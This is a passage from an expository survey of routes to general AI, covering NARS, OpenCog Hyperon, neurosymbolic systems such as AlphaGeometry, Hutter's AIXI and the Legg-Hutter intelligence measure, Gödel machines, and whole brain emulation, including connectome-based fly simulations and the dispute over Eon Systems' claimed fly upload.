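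This handles doubt elegantly, with far fewer mechanisms than Soar. But the example starts after something has already turned the sight of a bird into the terms "swan" and "white", and that step is much of what makes perception difficult. Wang himself names the versatility of the core technique as the main difficulty for any project that tries to build a whole mind from one method.

### OpenCog and Hyperon: many algorithms, one store of knowledge

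Ben Goertzel doubts that one method is enough. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe start from the problem of combinatorial explosion. A reasoning program with a hundred possible next steps has ten thousand possible pairs of steps and a million possible triples, so it soon has too many to search. They propose *cognitive synergy*, in which processes are matched so that when one has too many options, another can usually solve the problem or narrow it down. For instance, a process that spreads attention among related concepts can pick out the few facts a logical reasoner should consider.

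Such help requires the processes to share knowledge. In OpenCog, an open-source system that Goertzel's team released in 2008, they all read from and write to one large network of knowledge, the Atomspace. Unlike a link in an ordinary network, which joins two points, an Atomspace link can join several points and can also point to another link. This lets the network store statements about statements, such as "Anna doubts that Tom is a cat."

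OpenCog descends from Goertzel's Webmind of the late 1990s, through a system called Novamente. By about 2020 it had become too hard to use, and it ran so much more slowly than neural-network software, particularly on graphics chips, that combining the two was inefficient. The developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, *OpenCog Hyperon*, 2023). The new version, Hyperon, has its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves part of the Atomspace. A program can therefore examine and rewrite other programs, or itself, with the same operations it uses on facts. The team hopes this will eventually let the system improve its own code.

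Goertzel and colleagues believe that language models, and systems centred on them, cannot achieve human-level AGI because it has too many interdependent parts. The same interdependence makes their own design hard to test. Goertzel and Monroe cite an argument that ten processes may work very well together even if no five of them do. If so, poor performance by a half-built system would not be evidence against the design, and its supporters could go on believing in it for a very long time. Goertzel and colleagues still described Hyperon as in progress in 2023, decades after Webmind.

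### Four kinds of design

Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of design:

- **Symbolic** designs treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols.
- **Emergentist** designs expect reasoning to arise from many simple interacting units, such as artificial neurons.
- **Hybrid** designs combine the two.
- **Universalist** designs begin with a mathematically ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, and try to scale it down.

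NARS is closest to the symbolic kind, although it attaches numbers to its beliefs. Soar also began as a symbolic system but has moved towards the hybrid kind, since it now has a system for visual imagery and learns numerical preferences from reward. OpenCog was designed as a hybrid. Large language models came after the survey but fit its emergentist description well.

Wang classifies projects by how their designers build them, which groups them differently. Soar and OpenCog are both "integrated" because their designers draw up the architecture first and then fill in the modules. NARS and ChatGPT are "unified" because each extends one core technique.

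Hybrid approaches have been gaining support within this tradition. In *The Artificial Scientist*, Bennett (2021) compared logic-based, emergentist and universalist approaches and concluded that a machine able to do science would need a unified or hybrid approach.

### Neural networks joined to explicit rules

Marcus has been one of the most persistent and vocal advocates of *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with symbols or programs. He says neural networks learn well from raw data but produce fluent falsehoods because they keep no explicit record of which individuals exist and what is true of each. In his 2020 essay *The Next Decade in AI*, he proposes a hybrid that also has a large stock of background knowledge and a way to reason over it.

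AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is probably the clearest success for this idea. It solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads, the hardest contests for school pupils. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to the given facts until it reaches the desired conclusion or can deduce nothing new. If it gets stuck, a language model adds an extra construction, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two matching halves, which lets the engine finish the proof.

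AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, where the best earlier program had solved 10. Its important feature is the division of labour between a neural network, which suggests constructions, and a symbolic engine, which checks every step. Choosing a construction takes something like intuition, because the possibilities are endless, and a network can learn this from examples. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the engine would reject any invalid step.

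The success did not show that olympiad mathematics requires such a pairing, because in July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language, with no separate deduction engine. An engine that guarantees each step is still valuable for long proofs that nobody wants to check by hand, but this is a weaker claim than Marcus's.

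François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wants to apply a similar division of labour to problems of every kind. In his view, understanding a new task means finding a short program that reproduces the examples. The obstacle is again the number of candidates. With 50 basic operations, there are 50¹⁰ possible ten-step programs, or about 100 million billion. If a neural network could reliably narrow each step to the three most promising operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, would remain, and a computer could test them all. But if the network leaves out the right operation at even one step, the search never finds the program, so the approach depends heavily on how well the network chooses operations for unfamiliar tasks. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue this kind of program search as a route to AGI.

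A small experiment from October 2026 illustrates what explicit rules can add. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simple grid games, with tasks such as pressing a button to open a door and avoiding lava. A neural network uses a picture of the grid to estimate what each square contains. Written rules then predict the effect of every move. For example, if the agent moves right and there is no wall there, it will be one square further right. The network learned to recognise individual squares without labels for them, using the rules and a few facts about each whole game, such as whether the agent reached the goal.

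The system recognised objects much more accurately than a purely neural system and another neurosymbolic one, and its plans were more robust. Replacing the relevant rules also let it handle, without retraining, a door that opened and closed at every step. However, the experimenters had to supply a complete and correct set of rules for a world without chance or hidden information, and real environments do not come with such a set.

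### Who supplies the knowledge?

Critics have asked this question about symbolic AI for forty years. The expert systems of the 1980s did well within narrow subjects but were brittle outside them. Douglas Lenat's example was a program for diagnosing skin disease that might diagnose measles if someone described a rusty car to it. Lenat thought these systems needed common sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write it down by hand. The team expected to encode at least a million facts and eventually entered many times that number, but Cyc never became able to learn the rest for itself. Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" turns this experience into a rule that general methods with more computation eventually overtake hand-built knowledge.

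The objection applies more to some designs than to others. Goertzel recalls that even as a young man he found the idea of encoding all human knowledge by hand "absurd", and both NARS and OpenCog are supposed to learn most of what they know. But a system that can learn in principle may still learn too slowly or too narrowly to be useful, and Laird's account of Soar suggests that this has been the usual problem.

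Some recent projects use language models to supply knowledge that Soar lacks. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), they write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, a Soar agent that reaches an impasse queries a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. This gives the agent access to broad common sense, and it need not query the model again for the same problem. But because chunking preserves whatever reasoning resolved the impasse, a mistake by the language model could also become a permanent rule.

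Defenders of the symbolic tradition also reply that the leading language models have become hybrids. They run searches, call calculators, and write programs that an ordinary computer executes, and a program is as symbolic as anything in Soar. Marcus made a similar argument in 2025. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, likewise counts language models that consult outside databases or mathematical software as neurosymbolic. He sees a general shift towards modular designs with separate parts for perception, memory, reasoning and decision. His main reason is reliability, since a safety-critical system can be allowed to fail only about once in a hundred million hours, and he thinks no AI component can currently meet that standard.

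Agents built on language models resemble the older cognitive architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as its model for describing these agents, with a working memory, long-term memories and a repeating cycle of proposing, evaluating and carrying out actions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) catalogues the mechanisms of the older systems as solutions to recurring control problems.

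In Soar and AlphaGeometry, people decided which part would do what. A language model that writes code, however, makes many of those decisions itself, having learned to do so mostly from data: whether the problem calls for a program, what the program should do, and whether to trust the result. Its success is good evidence that explicit symbols are useful to an intelligent system, but much weaker evidence that people have to design the system that uses them.

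## Deriving general intelligence from a mathematical ideal

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, first defines a perfectly intelligent agent mathematically, ignoring how much computation it would need, and then looks for practical programs that approximate it. Soar and OpenCog, by contrast, began as sets of components that their designers hoped would together produce general intelligence.

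Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagines unlimited computing power to argue that AI research should start from a mathematical ideal. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every possible game. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard, because nobody has stated precisely what problem the computer should solve. Hutter concludes that AI lacks a definition of its problem, and he offers his theory as one.

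The theory has no built-in rules of logic. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) thinks the field made an early mistake in choosing deduction as its foundation. He starts from induction, the inference of general patterns from past observations, and expects logical reasoning to emerge in an agent if it helps the agent succeed.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop at which AI began as a field, published a general theory of prediction in 1964. He treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. An ideal observer keeps all the programs whose output matches the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The observer's prediction is the weighted average of their predictions.

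The weights are a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10, from the rule 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. If the program for the second rule is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller, so the observer is almost certain of 10. If the next number is 58, the observer discards the first program, and the second counts for more in later predictions.

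This method learns from little data. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a string of 0s and 1s, and the observer always predicts the digit with more weight. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights initially sum to at most 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the observer can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the string is.

### AIXI

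Solomonoff's observer only watches. Hutter's agent, AIXI, also acts. In each cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ, until its life ends at cycle *m*. It chooses each action by this rule:

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2⁻ˡ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **Σ 2⁻ˡ** adds up Solomonoff's weights for every program that would respond to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The agent has already lived through the first part of that sequence, so any program that contradicts its experience drops out.
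- **[*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ]** is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- **max Σ**, repeated for every remaining cycle, is the planning. Each Σ averages over what the agent might observe next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
- **arg max** picks the action *a*ₖ that leads to the highest expected total.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, and one is two bits shorter, which makes it four times as likely (80% against 20%). Under both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 1 each time. The right lever gives nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. With one cycle left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right one gives only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. With ten cycles left, it tries the right lever first. Staying on the left would earn 10, but one pull on the right reveals which program is true,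 so AIXI can use the better lever from then on, for an expected total of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2. AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to explore, because it does so whenever the information gained raises its expected total reward.

By construction, no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. A specialized agent can still beat it in a particular environment, especially early on. AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of the world, and Hutter notes that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

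The theory does not require a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a more general utility function, which assigns a value to the agent's whole history. An optimal agent still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that the effect of events on this value approaches zero the further in the future they occur.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

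Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same ideas into a measure of intelligence for any agent. They collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for an agent *π* is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. *V* is the reward the agent can expect in a given environment. *K* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

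For a toy version, take just two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 |

Agent A scores 128 times as high as B, and about twice as high as C, which masters the complex environment and does moderately well in the simple one. The full measure is less lopsided because complex environments outnumber simple ones. A hundred environments of complexity 10 would together carry almost as much weight as the simple one here.

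Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can play only chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A learner that also remembers its previous action ranks higher, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between "up" and "down" brings a reward. One that looks two steps ahead does even better in a game where climbing a slide brings no reward but sliding down brings a large one. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank, but they suggest that the human score might be unimpressive because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

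Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, whereas Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as an important goal for engineers but not as part of the definition. Wang's definition is closer to the problem engineers face, since an agent with unlimited computation can avoid most of the hard choices about what to remember and what to think about.

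### The Gödel machine

AIXI's beliefs change with experience, but its decision rule never does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. It works in three steps:

1. A programmer supplies an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility that the machine should maximise.
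2. While the first program acts in the world, the proof searcher generates possible replacements for the machine's code. For each one it looks for a proof that switching to the new code now would bring more utility than leaving the old code in place.
3. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its old code, it can still find a better replacement later. A valid proof that it should switch now therefore also shows that it should not wait for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available given the axioms and the machine's resources, not just an improvement on the old code.

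The proofs are hard to find. A searcher that tries every candidate in order of length needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a proof about a real program would be far longer than 100 bits. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs, so it can find a long proof much sooner if the proof has a regular structure, though many useful proofs may not have one.

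Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, even with unlimited time. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who says humans "cannot do much either" when no proof exists. But engineers constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but cannot prove. A programmer might prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps, but nobody can prove the benefit of a new way of teaching a robot to walk, because it depends on floors, motors and accidents that no one has captured in axioms.

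Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, written with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, calls the demand for proof impractical and takes the engineers' approach instead. It describes an AI that keeps changes to its own code if they improve its performance in tests. This makes self-improvement feasible but gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, since a change that does well in the tests may still do harm elsewhere.

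### Objections and replies

No computer can run AIXI, because its formula sums over all programs. Some of these run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. To address this, Hutter first proposed AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each a time limit *t*. He showed that it is at least as good, in a formal sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But its computation time is on the order of *t* × 2ˡ, which makes it infeasible even when programs are limited to 100 bits.

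A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, runs on ordinary computers. It replaces the sum over all programs with a prediction method from data compression, and it samples possible futures at random because it cannot examine them all. Hutter reports that the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. He thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games in this way. DeepMind came fairly close in 2015 with an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games using a neural network rather than an approximation of AIXI.

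The intelligence measure has the same problem, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter proposed testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness developed a practical test from the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Hutter says that such approximations have ranked simple systems consistently.

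The choice of *reference machine* is a more awkward problem because it is a flaw in the ideal itself. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If another reference machine swapped the complexities of the two environments in the toy example, perhaps because it had a built-in instruction for the second one, agent B would beat A by 128 to 1. Legg and Hutter point out that translating between two machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter, and they expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Still, a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

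With enough data, Solomonoff's observer recovers from an unlucky choice of machine, but AIXI may not, because its actions affect which data it sees. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), later work by Hutter and others showed that a bad choice of weights can prevent this. For example, the weights might strongly favour a world in which any action except staying still permanently ends reward. AIXI would then never move, and so never discover its mistake. One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight and acts for a while as though it were true.

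Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but argues that Occam's razor does not justify these particular weights. Legg and Hutter partly answer this by pointing out that nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally, so every such measure has to favour some over others. That makes some preference unavoidable without showing that simplicity is the right one.

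AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. For the same reason, one AIXI cannot correctly model another. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, a post on a discussion forum, warns that an agent without a model of itself might drop an anvil on its head. The formula assumes that the agent will keep choosing actions until cycle *m*, whatever happens to the machine that runs it. The Gödel machine avoids part of this problem because its axioms describe its own hardware and code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends Hutter's theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the environment and can reason about others like them.

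### Universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, gave the theory a new role in their June 2026 report for Google DeepMind. They place AGI and superintelligence on a single continuous scale, the Legg and Hutter score, before discussing four pathways from one to the other. The scale extends far beyond human ability, with AIXI at the top. The report does not calculate the score of any real system or set a number for AGI. The theory also provides an upper limit on, for instance, how much any system could learn from a given amount of data.

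They warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning method. A fair comparison would first give AIXI all the model's training data. A specialised system might still outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, but its advantage would eventually disappear as the tests became more varied.

Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to interpret current practice. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. The loss that training lowers in a language model is, apart from the choice of units, the number of bits needed to store the text using that model. Hutter relied on this equivalence in 2006 when he launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, arguing that compressing it very well would require a great deal of knowledge about the world. Training a language model to predict internet text can therefore be seen as a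 rough, practical approximation of Solomonoff induction. Developers would then add planning to get something like AIXI.

Even planning may be mostly prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an ideal agent, AIQI, that learns to predict how much reward will follow each action over a fixed number of steps. It uses these predictions to choose actions, without simulating possible futures step by step.

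Genewein and colleagues take these results as some reason to think that today's methods could in principle reach superintelligence, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The gap between principle and practice is very wide. The theory does not specify how much data or computation would be enough, and brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computation for steady gains. The theory also has not been the main source of progress in AI so far. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of an engine but not how to build one.

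## Copying the human brain

The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts, but nobody has a complete theory of how it works. Researchers who use it as a model follow two strategies. *Whole brain emulation* means scanning a particular brain and running a detailed computer model of it, ideally without having to understand how it produces intelligence. The other strategy is to discover some of the brain's principles and build them into a machine that need not resemble a brain.

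Emulating a person means reproducing the processes inside the brain as well as the behaviour, whereas imitation only copies the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

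### From a preserved brain to a running program

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who drew on a workshop they had held at Oxford the year before. It has four steps:

1. **Preserve.** Chemicals fix the brain's tissue so that its fine structure survives handling.
2. **Scan.** A machine cuts the brain into very thin slices, and an electron microscope photographs them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, so the scan has to resolve details of about 5 nanometres.
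3. **Reconstruct.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) and estimates how each part behaves.
4. **Simulate.** A computer updates the state of every part many times a second. It also simulates a body and its surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and control.

The plan assumes that some details do not matter. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the chips do to the data and ignores the electric currents inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain has a similar cut-off, below which a simplified model is good enough, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if it does not. The required computing power depends heavily on where the cut-off lies. These are their estimates for a human brain in real time:

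| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons and their electrical pulses, or spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Chemical concentrations in each compartment | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
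| Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The third row, for instance, assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. The earlier dates are extrapolated from supercomputers and the later ones from ordinary computers. Most workshop participants expected the requirement to fall within the second to fourth rows, which still leaves a ten-million-fold range.

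The most optimistic dates were too early. In 2022, Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark. But processing speed no longer looks like the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues think the lack of biological data is a more fundamental problem. Within hardware, they are more concerned about memory and the connections between chips than about speed.

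### Personal survival and an economy of copies

For transhumanists, emulation offered a way to survive the death of the body. A person who existed as software could keep backup copies, which Sandberg and Bostrom list under "digital immortality". Emulation also gave people a reason to have their brains preserved, as Max More had arranged to do, since a preserved brain could be kept until scanning technology was good enough. Fight Aging!, a life-extension blog, welcomed the 2008 plan as a tiny step towards a future in which a brain could be spread over a thousand locations, so that no single accident could destroy it.

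The scanning destroys the original brain, which raises the question of whether the copy would be the same person or someone new with the dead person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom treat that question as separate from whether the copy behaves correctly, and they set it aside along with the question of whether the copy would be conscious.

Robin Hanson was more interested in what copyable workers would do to the economy. He attended the Oxford workshop and, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quoted its report as saying that the economic impact of such workers "could be immense". In *The Age of Em* (2016) he uses standard economics to work out the consequences. He thinks this is possible because emulations would have human minds, so much of what social scientists know about people would still apply. He disagrees with the event-horizon school, which considers such forecasts impossible.

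Hanson's central argument is that competition between emulations would drive wages down towards the cost of running them. If running an emulated engineer costs $2 an hour and employers pay $50, anyone with access to the software can profit by making another copy, and the wage falls towards $2 as copies multiply. People who live by their labour would lose their income, while owners of land, computers and company shares could become very rich. Because factories can make computers far faster than parents can raise children, Hanson expects the economy to double about every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. Many emulations would also think much faster than people, which would make them examples of Vinge's "weak superhumanity".

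Hanson's forecast depends on emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. If another kind comes first, it could supply the cheap labour, but there would be much less reason to expect it to have human habits and motives. The order he assumed now looks unlikely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", whereas several AI companies hope to build AGI within years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on LessWrong, considers the hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking during the development of superintelligence, which would require them to arrive in time.

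### What researchers have mapped and simulated

A *connectome* is a map of the connections between neurons. The first complete one, from 1986, covers the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, no one has completely emulated the worm. One of the most detailed models, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons and a body, and can wriggle towards a chemical signal.

Mapping has advanced much faster than simulation. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A later map of a male fly covers about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord.

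The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the fly's brain, but ten times as many synapses (523 million). Software found these synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A similar block of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

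Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, in large part because checking the map would be so expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better software has since greatly reduced the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues believe it could now cost about as much as imaging, at least for blocks of a cubic millimetre. Storage would still be a problem, since the images of a whole mouse brain would take up about a billion gigabytes.

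The most complete simulation so far, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), uses the fly connectome to model more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. The constant is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the team had to fit. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-taste neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

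Shiu and colleagues then activated or silenced simulated neurons involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it reproduces only a few well-studied circuits. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and it leaves out learning, most effects of brain chemistry, and the direct electrical connections between neurons.

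Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a connectome and set the unknown properties of each cell type by training the model to detect motion in film clips. Individual neurons in the model then responded to light, dark and direction of movement much as the real ones do, although the training used no recordings of those neurons.

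### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly whose body, it said, was controlled by an emulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly.

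Neuroscientists objected strongly to Eon's claim that it had uploaded a fly. Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body when the system seemed to have no model of the nerve cord. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests. Their objections carry more weight because these critics are not hostile to uploading.

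An experiment published in August 2026 shows why a convincing video is poor evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network had done all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues think that random wiring would have worked just as well.

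Shiu and colleagues used a stricter test. They predicted the effect of silencing a particular neuron, then checked the prediction in living flies. The worm-fly hybrid could not be used to make such predictions because its neurons do not correspond to anything in a fly.

### Does a wiring map leave out too much?

Critics of emulation argue that a connectome is missing much of what makes a brain work. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B has five that are each three times as strong. B has more influence on C, even though counting synapses would give A twice as much. Electron microscope images give only limited information about the molecules that determine this strength. They also show a single moment, whereas synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and chemicals such as dopamine can change how whole circuits behave. The critics' best example is the worm, which researchers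 have not been able to emulate despite having its wiring diagram for decades.

Supporters reply that researchers can infer the missing information or measure it separately. The fly simulations relied on inference. Shiu and colleagues used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and Lappalainen's team recovered unknown properties by training their simulation. Some newer microscopy methods can measure missing information by labeling particular proteins, and researchers can also use light to switch on a genetically modified neuron and record how others respond. The connectome makes such experiments more manageable by showing which neurons are connected. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible one-way connections between pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them exist, which leaves around 2 million to test.

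Modeling neural activity still requires many recordings, even in small animals. One team trained a model on recordings from 284 worms, and it could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In mammals, measurement also has a physical limit. Researchers can take years to scan a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive, and the most they have recorded in a mouse is about a million of its roughly 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, and then apply those rules to larger brains. They describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

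The reply is fairly convincing for built-in behaviour such as feeding, where a rough estimate of synaptic strength was enough, but much weaker for memories. A single strength constant for the whole brain may reproduce behaviour that flies share, but what an individual fly has learned probably depends on differences between its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a good test: train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Nobody has yet passed this test. An emulation that failed it might still be useful to science or even as a route to AGI, but it would not help someone who hoped to survive as software.

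### Hawkins: one algorithm, repeated

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and founded Numenta, wants to understand the brain well enough to build something simpler. His theory concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that the regions of the neocortex all look alike because they perform the same basic operation. The unit that performs it is the *cortical column*, a patch up to about a millimetre across that runs through the thickness of the sheet. Hawkins estimates that humans have about 150,000 of these columns.

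Most accounts of vision describe a hierarchy in which early stages detect edges and only the last stages recognise whole objects. Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that every cortical column learns models of whole objects. Each column stores what it senses together with its location on the object, in a *reference frame* that works like map coordinates. As a finger moves over a coffee cup, a column receiving input from that finger learns where the rim and handle are.

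The columns then vote on what the object is. One finger on a smooth curve might be touching a cup, a ball or a can, while another on a handle might be touching a cup or a suitcase. Only the cup fits both, so the columns agree on it without a final stage to collect the evidence. Hawkins thinks the same machinery handles abstract ideas, and that thinking is a kind of movement through a reference frame. Machines built this way should learn objects from a few touches or glances and keep learning throughout their lives.

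There is good evidence for part of Hawkins's theory. An older region next to the neocortex contains *grid cells*, which fire at regular intervals as an animal moves and seem to provide coordinates for places. Hawkins proposes that every column in the neocortex has something similar, but the evidence for that is indirect. Some neuroscientists also doubt that columns are the basic units of the cortex. Numenta's researchers have used these principles to build software that recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them, but this is far from general intelligence.

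### Hassabis: neuroscience as a guide to algorithms

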